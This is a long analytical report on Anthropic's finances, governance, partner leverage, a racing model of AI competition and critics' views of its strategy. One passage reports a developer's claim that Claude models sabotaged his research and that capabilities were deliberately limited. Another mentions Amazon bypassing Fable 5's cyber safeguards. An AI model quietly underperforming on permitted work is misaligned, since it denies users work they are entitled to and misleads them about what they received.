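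The deals announced in April 2026 mostly match these documents. *The $73 Billion Hedge* (scenarica, 2026) reports that Google was to invest up to $40 billion, $10 billion of it immediately. Amazon was to invest $5 billion and up to $20 billion later, while Anthropic would spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over a decade. The contracts confirm Google's first $10 billion and put the cloud spending slightly higher, at $110 billion.

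The later payments are less clear. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports up to $20 billion of further financing from Google, while *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports $30 billion. The gap may be explained by Google's option to buy $10 billion of shares at the listing, which reduces the later financing. Zinner's figures for Amazon are also $5 billion lower than the announcement. They would match if Amazon had already paid that $5 billion, which would also explain its $18 billion total.

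Both investors attached conditions to this money. Google can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon pays in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. Anthropic blacked out the targets and milestones in the contracts it published, so outsiders can't judge how close it might come to missing one. Anthropic had drawn none of Google's further financing by the end of June.

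Anthropic owes the three minimums even if it doesn't use the computers, and it can end each contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it. Spread evenly, the minimums come to about $34 billion a year, or roughly half of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Actual payments will be less even because Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity.

Anthropic may be more exposed to SpaceX, whose AI subsidiary makes the competing Grok models. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, more than the three cloud minimums combined. From early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk could then take away much of Anthropic's computing power within months without needing a vote or a board seat.

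SpaceX would lose a lot of money from that decision. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that SpaceX's contract with Anthropic is worth about 63 percent of its revenue each year. Amazon also has a lot to lose, since it values its position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. These partners can hurt Anthropic badly, but a threat to ruin it would not be very believable.

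### Why the partners have few votes

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as the shares on sale to the public but generally no votes. If either company sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become ordinary voting shares.

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold Class T shares, which pay nothing but let them elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Under the arrangement Anthropic set out in 2023, they choose their own successors, so Amazon cannot buy a seat on the Trust.

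The founders jointly own a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors, so Amazon and Google couldn't outvote them even if they had ordinary votes. Employees have Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters. Rijo reports that employees lose these shares if they join a competitor.

The Trust protects the company better against a hostile investor than against managers who gradually soften its positions. Trustees can replace directors, but the Trust doesn't run the company or negotiate its computing contracts. Mowshowitz expects it to gain real control only after enough founders leave, and thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. If managers softened a position to keep a supplier happy, the trustees would have to notice and care enough to change the board.

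Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may legally put safety ahead of profit. However, the directors have wide discretion over how to balance the two, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. People whom an unsafe model might harm cannot bring such a suit unless they own enough shares.

The contracts also cap Amazon's ownership at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, but each investor can waive its own cap, so Amazon's cap does little to protect Anthropic from Amazon. Amazon's projected stake of 14.7 percent is already above its cap, though the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing.

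The partners' lack of votes has a drawback for disclosure. Companies identify their main shareholders and related parties partly by who holds voting shares. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic's largest business relationships therefore fall outside the prospectus sections meant for such ties.

### What the competition regulators found

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, examined Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024. In September it decided that it could not investigate Amazon's as a merger because Anthropic's British revenue and the two companies' combined market share were too small, so it didn't need to decide whether Amazon had influence. In November it concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy.

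The CMA's Google decision is the best outside evidence that a partner did not control Anthropic, but it is out of date. Google has since invested at least $10 billion more, and Anthropic has promised Google over $120 billion. The CMA was also looking at competition, and a partner could have no effect on Anthropic's prices but still make it reluctant to support a law.

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were more worried. In January 2025 they published a report on the Amazon–Anthropic, Google–Anthropic and Microsoft–OpenAI partnerships, based partly on documents the FTC had ordered the companies to provide. They found that the cloud companies had obtained various rights to share revenue, be consulted, control some decisions or limit the developers' dealings with others. The developers also had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

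The staff warned that these terms could make changing suppliers expensive and could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others couldn't get. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Their findings are compatible with the CMA's, because a partner can learn a lot about a lab and have a right to be heard without being able to decide what the lab does.

### What Microsoft could do to OpenAI

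In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but within days it offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to accept, and the board brought Altman back. The board's legal control over the company gave it little leverage once a partner was ready to hire the staff and supply their computing power.

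Anthropic's Trust could face the same problem. If its directors removed Amodei over a safety dispute and Google or Amazon preferred the old management, either company could defeat the Trust by offering to hire the staff, without contacting the trustees. Nothing in the share structure would prevent this.

Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models have also caused a safety lapse. The two companies had a joint board to review important releases. In 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine with GPT-4 in India before that board approved it. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it. No similar case involving Amazon or Google and a Claude model has become public.

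OpenAI has gradually negotiated its way out of many of Microsoft's rights.

| | Early 2025 | After October 2025 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive, until OpenAI's board declares human-level AI | Runs to 2032, covers human-level AI, exclusive only until then | No longer exclusive |
| Computing | Microsoft has first refusal | No first refusal, but $250 billion promised to Microsoft | Microsoft remains the main cloud partner |
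| Selling OpenAI's models on other clouds | Mostly barred | Allowed in some cases | Allowed |

The first row includes a concession by OpenAI, which gained more commercial freedom but gave up a restriction it had presented as a safeguard. Its board could once have ended Microsoft's access by declaring that OpenAI had built human-level AI, a power meant to keep such a system out of ordinary commerce. Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel has to confirm the declaration, and Microsoft keeps its licence to the models and products even if the panel does so.

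The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but did not control it. Four months earlier, the CMA had found that Google had no such influence over Anthropic. One likely reason is that Anthropic always had more than one large cloud partner. It also sells Claude through all three big clouds, so none has had the exclusive position Microsoft once had with OpenAI.

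Anthropic may nonetheless find it harder than OpenAI to cut its computing bills. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts as non-cancelable, and none of OpenAI's. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic had to publish its terms to sell shares, while OpenAI's terms are mostly secret.

### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

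Amazon did Anthropic serious commercial damage in June 2026, apparently without intending to. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9 as a safer version of Mythos, and found a way around its protections against cyberattacks. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon told Anthropic promptly.

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials on a call he had scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. By the next evening, the Commerce Department had imposed the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models.

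Jassy may not have been the only cause. A source told Reuters that he was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, 2026). Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about other labs' models. Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic and had little to gain from a ban.

Warning a government about a dangerous flaw is also close to what Anthropic wants outside evaluators to do. But most people who find a flaw in an AI model don't have Amazon's access to the White House. Amazon's size gave its warning an influence that Anthropic couldn't control, and a less friendly partner could deliberately use the same access to put pressure on Anthropic. There is no sign that Amazon asked Anthropic for anything in return for silence, or that Anthropic changed a policy to avoid another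 such warning.

### Releases and early access

Google's revenue targets give Anthropic a financial reason to release models sooner. If Anthropic held back a valuable model and missed a target, Google could defer money that Anthropic might be counting on. This is the clearest way a partnership could speed up a release, since nobody at Google would need to ask for an earlier date.

So far Anthropic hasn't acted as if it had to release models early to meet the targets. It signed the Google agreement in March and the Amazon agreement in April, while holding back its Mythos-class models until it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast then, so it could delay a model without much risk of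 missing a target.

During those months, Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to find weaknesses in their software. The first group it announced included its partners Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic had good reason to include them, because much of the world's software runs on their systems, but they also learned what the model could do before most of Anthropic's other customers and competitors. This is the kind of advantage the FTC's staff worried about.

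### Speaking against a partner's interests

Anthropic sometimes opposes Amazon and Google, as it did over the proposed freeze on state AI laws. But it has also publicly sided with Google. When the US Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, Anthropic argued that losing Google's investment would harm Anthropic. The department dropped the proposal in early 2025. Anthropic was defending its own funding, but doing so also served Google's interests.

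Chip export controls are a clearer test. They limit which AI chips American companies can sell abroad, mainly to keep the most powerful ones out of China. Nvidia sells most of those chips and wants access to the Chinese market. It became an Anthropic partner in late 2025, when it committed up to $10 billion, and Amodei has acknowledged how dependent Anthropic is on its partners.

Nvidia's investment did not stop Amodei from publicly opposing sales of advanced chips to China. At Davos in January 2026, about two months after Nvidia's announcement, he compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In July he was still arguing against them, while denying that Anthropic wanted to ban open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download (Chen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*). Others in the industry had blamed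 Anthropic for pushing the government towards a stricter stance, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

Anthropic had also previously taken a position that could cost its cloud partners money. In April 2025 it supported the "diffusion rule", which would have limited chip exports to most countries, and asked the government to tighten parts of it. Google, already one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers, had complained a month earlier that the rule overburdened American cloud providers, and Microsoft had asked for looser limits.

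These cases are good evidence that Anthropic can still speak against its partners, but weaker evidence that it will do so when speaking also harms Anthropic. Export controls slow down Chinese developers, and in July the Chinese lab Moonshot released a model that ranked above most of what Anthropic and OpenAI offered. Anthropic would have had a commercial reason to support the controls even if it had never cared about safety. It does give up some sales for its position on China, since it refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control.

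OpenAI faces the same Chinese competitors as Anthropic, but according to Mowshowitz, it has stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic has continued to support them. Commercial interest alone therefore doesn't explain Anthropic's position very well.

Nvidia also has less leverage over Anthropic than the size of its investment suggests. Anthropic runs many of its models on Google's and Amazon's own chips, so it would have alternatives if Nvidia became hostile. Because those chips compete with Nvidia's, Google and Amazon also have less reason to defend Nvidia's sales in China. A developer that relied entirely on Nvidia might have been more careful.

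The lab was free to speak, but the government still scrapped the diffusion rule in May 2025 and later allowed Nvidia to sell more powerful chips to China. A lab can openly disagree with a partner and have little influence, especially when the president listens to that partner.

### What customers changed

Customers have influenced Anthropic more than any partner is known to have. On June 9, 2026, the company began keeping users' prompts to its Mythos-class models, and the models' answers, for 30 days. Claude Help Center's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes this as a safety requirement on every platform. The change overrode agreements with some businesses to keep none of their data.

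Anthropic had a sensible reason for the rule. Some attackers steal a legitimate company's login details and use its account, and each request can look harmless on its own. To catch them, someone needs records they can check for unusual behaviour.

Many businesses can't easily let a supplier store confidential material, and a bank or hospital might choose another model. Mowshowitz lists the retention rule among several problems Anthropic had during a disappointing third quarter. Its effect would be hard to separate from those of the other problems, which included an impressive new model from OpenAI.

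In September Anthropic announced a replacement that stores the records in cloud infrastructure the customer controls (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers and its three cloud partners. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention.

Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by November 23 enterprise customers could keep the records on their own servers. The new arrangement may protect people about as well as the old one if Anthropic can still examine suspicious activity quickly. The temporary exemption is harder to defend because Anthropic let some customers use a powerful model for up to twelve weeks without the records it had called necessary in June.

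In Amodei's theory, customers help raise safety standards, but in this case they pushed to lower them. The cloud companies may have pushed too, since their marketplaces bring in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue and they would have heard the same complaints. But nobody has reported that the cloud companies demanded the change, and customers had enough reason to demand it themselves.

### What public shareholders can and can't do

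Anthropic's listing raised $81.34 billion, from 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). That beat the $75 billion record that SpaceX set in June. Most of the money gives Anthropic an alternative to conditional financing from Google and Amazon, because buyers of ordinary shares can't ask for their money back if revenue falls short.

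The listing did not end the reliance on partners, though. Google agreed to buy about another $10 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale alongside the listing. The $81 billion would cover the minimum payments to the three cloud companies for less than two and a half years.

New shareholders can't take control of the company. Together they have less than half of the general votes, and they have no say over the directors the Trust appoints. A fund that disliked a safety delay could sell its shares, complain publicly or sue, but it couldn't replace the chief executive.

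A falling share price would still hurt Anthropic, which pays staff partly in shares and may want to sell more shares to pay for computers. If the price dropped each time it delayed a model, Anthropic would find it harder to hire researchers and raise money, and both matter to its influence. Amazon and Google own their stakes partly to sell computing power and have reasons to be patient, but an investor who bought shares in November to make a profit may have no such reason.

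Amodei was open with these investors about the company's purpose. Before ringing the opening bell, he said there was a "gigantic difference" between paying little attention to safety and being obsessed with it, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Eleven days later he announced the six-week delay in pretraining. That is an encouraging early sign, but the shares had closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day, and investors may be less tolerant after a bad quarter.

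The founders plan to give away 80 percent of their equity, and Anthropic is putting 5 percent of its shares into a new public benefit fund. This reduces the founders' personal gain from a higher share price. But charities will lose money if the price falls, so a founder could come to see a profitable release as a way of doing good. Amodei will vote some of the charities' shares himself, under two agreements Rijo found among the contracts.

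### Partners or rivals?

Competition is a simpler explanation for many of the compromises that critics blame on Anthropic's investors. Anthropic said it dropped its pledge to pause because it feared falling behind, a reason that would apply even if it owned every computer it used. Google DeepMind doesn't depend on outside suppliers, and it still released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

| Event in 2026 | Main source of pressure | Role of partners |
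|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Rivals | None known |
| It withdraws Fable 5 | Government | Amazon reported the flaw |
| It loosens data retention | Customers, who could move to rivals | Helped design the new system |
| It commits hundreds of billions to computing | Rivals | Sell the computing and finance some of it |

The two pressures are hardest to separate in the last row. Anthropic needs so many computers because its rivals have them, and it needs partners because it can't yet supply those computers itself. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve its own AI. It also doesn't intend to slow down alone. Competition therefore leads Anthropic into contracts that continue for years, whatever its rivals do.

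An agreement among all the leading labs to slow down would show whether competition or its cloud contracts put more pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic would no longer fear that OpenAI or Google might overtake it, but it would still owe the cloud companies their minimum payments. It has enough cash to slow down for some months, but a limit lasting several years would be much harder to afford. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might be unwilling to forgive the payments, because they need customers for the data centres they are building.

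## Does staying an independent competitor cost more safety than the influence adds?

Anthropic's cloud contracts help keep it at the frontier, where Amodei thinks a company can do the most to raise its rivals' standards. But each stronger Claude model also gives OpenAI and Google a reason to build their next model sooner, which leaves everyone less time to learn how to control their models. If this harm outweighs the good Anthropic's example does, the world might be safer if the company were smaller, belonged to a competitor or had never existed.

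Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, had raised this objection by April 2023, soon after Claude was released. He worried that Anthropic's plan depended on trusting its leaders to be more careful than everyone else. Without that trust, he wrote, its supporters were only "adding another player to an AI arms race".

An extra competitor could make the others less careful, and it could also make them faster. A well-known model of AI racing covers the first effect.

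### Why more competitors can mean less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

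A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*µ*. It also makes a disaster more likely if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the cut costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

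*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win, so it worries less about the disaster it would cause by winning. The benefit of cutting corners stays the same.

| Teams | Chance of disaster, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster, *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
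| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

These percentages illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts. Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge, which favours absorption. But the benefit is small in a crowded race. If Google bought Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and several Chinese developers would remain, so the change would be more like going from five teams to four than from three to two. The reduction might not last either, since unhappy researchers could leave and start another lab.

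The formula also shows what an extra lab would have to achieve to make up for the danger it adds. Enmity and the number of labs affect the risk only through their product, so a third lab does no harm if its presence lowers enmity by a third. It could also reduce how much precautions set every lab back in the race, which has the same effect as raising *µ*. If a third lab published safety methods that halved this setback, the chance of disaster would fall from 50 percent with two labs to 33 percent with three. This is the model's version of a race to the top, and it can work only if the methods are good and the other labs use them.

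The model assumes that all the teams are alike, but a safety-focused lab says it is different. Suppose a lab that always takes every precaution joins two ordinary teams, with *µ* and *e* both at 1. Solving the model again gives a chance of disaster of almost exactly 50 percent, the same as without the careful lab. That lab wins only about 4 percent of the time, so the others barely need to take it into account. It would have to skip some precautions to become a serious competitor, and doing so would start to add to the danger.

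Even in the model, merging teams can raise the risk of disaster. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. But merging raises the risk only when skill matters much more than cutting corners.

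The real race differs from the model in several ways. No company wins it permanently, and companies can learn from one another's accidents. Some precautions also improve the product, as training from human preferences did. A reader made a similar point in a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. A merger in the model only removes a team, while a real one would also bring Anthropic's researchers and much of its computing power to Google. Google might then move faster than either company does now.

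### A letter from a former employee

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a team that built its internal research infrastructure, and left around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote of no longer feeling confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

The letter describes Amodei as driven by immense care for the world and credits Anthropic with setting important precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable research, working with politicians and raising awareness of AI's risks. It also praises Anthropic's recent sacrifices, including embedding evaluators, delaying pretraining and moving many researchers from improving models to making them safer.

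Zarkesh nonetheless thinks Anthropic has sped up the race considerably. Its models advance the frontier and press OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They also help Chinese developers through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do research that makes models more capable. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind. If employees believe their company is the one most likely to do good, they can justify almost any compromise that keeps it ahead.

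In the letter, Zarkesh argues that Anthropic has a reason to keep thinking badly of its rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI. Anthropic justifies its place in the race partly by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so a kinder view of them would make its own speed harder to defend. Zarkesh believes this distrust has held back cooperation between the labs and between countries. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* applies this to the race to the top, arguing that a good example has less effect on companies that don't trust whoever is setting it.

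If Zarkesh is right, Anthropic increases both the number of teams and the enmity between them. But Zarkesh relies on personal experience in the letter, and doesn't say how much faster the race became or name an agreement that the distrust prevented. Zarkesh says hundreds of conversations after leaving, including some with employees of other labs, strengthened these doubts about Anthropic. Those employees would have had their own reasons to say Anthropic misjudged them.

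Zarkesh called OpenAI's release of its perplexity figures an "olive branch" and worried that Anthropic would find reasonable arguments against any shared way of limiting the pace. Three days after Zarkesh last updated the letter, Anthropic published its own figures, which was more cooperative than readers of the letter would have expected. It also argued that the measure would be a poor way to limit the pace. Zarkesh had raised much the same technical problem, so the argument is probably sound, but a company that wanted to avoid limits could make it just as convincingly.

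In the racing model, sharing such figures raises the risk of disaster by revealing capabilities, but can lower it by building trust. With two teams and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams go from knowing nothing about anyone's capabilities to knowing everything. If sharing also halves their enmity, the chance falls to 42 percent.

### Would rivals have moved as fast without Anthropic?

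The current race began when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Anthropic did not start it. Some critics go back further and blame Amodei for helping to lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. That criticism may be fair, but it isn't an argument against Anthropic's independence. It shows that people worried about safety can also speed up the field while working for another company.

Anthropic's effect since then is harder to judge. OpenAI's models began improving much faster on its perplexity measure after February 2026, the same month that Constantin reports Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models. Despite the timing, OpenAI's improvement was probably under way before it could have reacted to Mythos, because companies plan large training runs well in advance.

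Amodei has described Anthropic's lead before the Mythos release as several months. If that is right, other companies would probably have built comparable models within a year even if Anthropic had never existed. That would limit how much Anthropic's inventions could have sped up frontier AI development, but not how much pressure it put on its rivals. OpenAI might have spent less on computers, or tested its models for longer, if Google had been its only serious rival, but nobody outside OpenAI has the evidence to say.

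*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a forum post, presents the claim that Anthropic encourages other companies and countries to race as more convincing than the claim that it brings powerful AI closer by itself. When only a few labs are openly trying to build human-level AI, one more makes the goal look real and makes others afraid of missing out. This has already happened, and closing Anthropic now would not undo it. The writer still thinks a public, credible move away from racing would help, depending on how Anthropic did it.

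*My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an early defence of the company, argued that if language models turned out not to lead to human-level AI, Anthropic's safety research would be less useful, but its part in the race would also do less harm. This defence is weaker now because that outcome is much harder to hope for. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, so language models are already helping to build their successors.

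Anthropic has tried to reduce some of the acceleration its products cause. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, quotes a spokesman who said the company had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. One example was kernel work, writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. Pietro Schirano, a developer who complained that Claude models sabotaged his research, said he had built a tool that sends such work to other companies' models.

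Schirano is only one user, and Anthropic denies weakening Claude's answers after training. But his reaction illustrates a general problem with one lab holding back a useful ability. Some of the work moves to its rivals, so the field slows down less than the lab does. The same would probably happen on a larger scale if Anthropic left the frontier and its customers, staff and computers became available to OpenAI and Google.

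### The critics of November 2026

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. It says the company uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the organisers' more specific charges that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its promise to pause and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

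The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians and the psychologist Steven Pinker. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the same nonprofit (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The list of signatories is impressive, but its breadth makes the statement less useful as evidence about acceleration. Holly Elmore, who wants to pause AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants to build it as fast as possible, both signed, and they can't both object to Anthropic's speed. Some signatories run AI companies themselves. They share a distrust of a company that seeks power for the common good, which would be reasonable even if Anthropic had slowed the race down.

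According to the statement, Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but it doesn't address whether they would be more careful without Anthropic. The statement could still reduce Anthropic's influence. Once a thousand people have publicly called the company unsafe, rivals may take less notice when recruits choose it for its safety practices.

Jacob Coxon addresses the race more directly. He spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and his resignation from Anthropic drew lawmakers' attention in September. Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reprints his announcement, in which he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Few people have worked inside both companies, so his verdict counts against the idea that Anthropic is a very different kind of competitor.

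Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory of the statement, doesn't claim to know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because you can do it more safely than others. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he argues that a company that does so has an even greater duty to "change the circumstances" that force the choice. By this standard, Anthropic's campaigning for limits on everyone matters more than any safety advantage it has over OpenAI.

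The fullest critique is *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long LessWrong post published on November 29. The writer infers that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then spend its lead on safety research before going further. The writer calls this strategy "deeply flawed" but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices in ways that would not have happened without it, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. These concessions are more credible than Anthropic's own claims because they come from a critic, though the writer has no better access than Anthropic to what happens inside rival labs.

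CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use when the time comes. In the racing model, when every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, so a leader with a tiny lead can take very little caution. If Anthropic's lead is under a month, a pause like its six-week pretraining delay would use up all of it. A takeover by Google might help, because the two companies together could be further ahead of OpenAI than either is alone. Google's executives would then decide whether to use that lead for safety.

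### Amodei's list of sacrifices

Amodei had answered some of these charges a month earlier. On October 19 Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised Anthropic's response to the leak of its draft bill and listed nine things he thought contradicted the company's image. The first four concern acceleration: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, computing deals worth $500 billion, Claude's growing role in AI development, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He also mentioned Anthropic's comment after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

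Amodei replied on October 21. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei called the first four ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and agreed that the company could have handled some of the others better, including the comment about second place. He then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer.

| Amodei's example | What other companies did |
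|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Large developers must now comply |
| Strict biological safeguards | OpenAI had a similar monitor a month before Anthropic activated ASL-3 |
| Holding back Mythos for four months | OpenAI also released some models to partners first, as it had in 2019 |
| An essay proposing new AI policies | No known change |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | OpenAI used similar wording, while xAI accepted the terms |
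| Supporting chip export controls | OpenAI stopped supporting them |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | No known change |
| Detailed reports on its models | Others publish reports, though the Future of Life Institute grades them lower |
| Giving 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund | No known change |

The list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but doing so doesn't necessarily influence anyone. Competitors can even learn from it where there is money to be made. Constantin reports Amodei saying that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological filters as a selling point against it. Under Amodei's theory, rivals should instead feel pressure to match such filters.

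SB 53 changed other companies' obligations more clearly than anything else on the list, but Encode, where Calvin works, helped sponsor that law, so Anthropic shares the credit with its critic. The practice that most clearly led a rival to respond, embedding outside evaluators, isn't one of the nine. Perhaps Amodei left it out because Anthropic had given up little for it so far. If so, the best example of Anthropic's influence was also one of the practices for which it gave up the least.

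Calling the first four items ordinary business doesn't answer the acceleration objection, because critics object to Anthropic's ordinary business. Amodei's stronger argument is that the race to the top works far better when a lab is at the frontier, so Anthropic has to build chips, buy computers and automate research like its competitors. But he doesn't estimate how much danger this adds or how much his influence removes. Holding back Mythos also gained less time than he might have hoped. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

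### Could an evaluator do the same job?

METR studies frontier models but doesn't build them, so it doesn't add a competitor. It has still had a good deal of influence. It introduced the idea behind safety frameworks, and it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about Anthropic's own models. Its yearly spending is a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer spends on computers.

Unlike Anthropic, METR can't show that a safeguard is affordable in a product with millions of users, or hire away the researchers who would have built OpenAI's next model. Most importantly, it depends on companies to give it access, and Altman promised employee-level access only after Amodei did. A company also keeps a lot of control after it grants access. Apollo Research, for example, complained that OpenAI narrowed its pilot.

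Outside evaluators also can't remove the need for trust. Zarkesh points out that any agreement to slow down will involve ambiguous cases, and that each lab will have to believe the others are following the spirit of the agreement. Anthropic can't easily act as a neutral judge of labs it competes with. METR might be better placed to build trust, since it has no model to sell and OpenAI has less reason to suspect its motives.

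Other organisations already cover much of the remaining work. Encode helped pass a state law, the Future of Life Institute publicly compares companies, and academics and small research groups publish safety methods. They rely on frontier companies for information, but they don't need any particular company to stay in the lead. A cooperative lab in second or third place could give METR access and test a new safeguard with real customers, while speeding up the race less than a leading lab would.

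Anthropic was most useful when it was the first to adopt practices that nobody could require. Governments could take over part of that role by giving evaluators a legal right of access to every frontier company. METR would then no longer need Anthropic's example to persuade OpenAI, and Anthropic would have a weaker argument for staying at the frontier. Until such laws exist, evaluators need at least one frontier developer willing to let them in before its rivals do.
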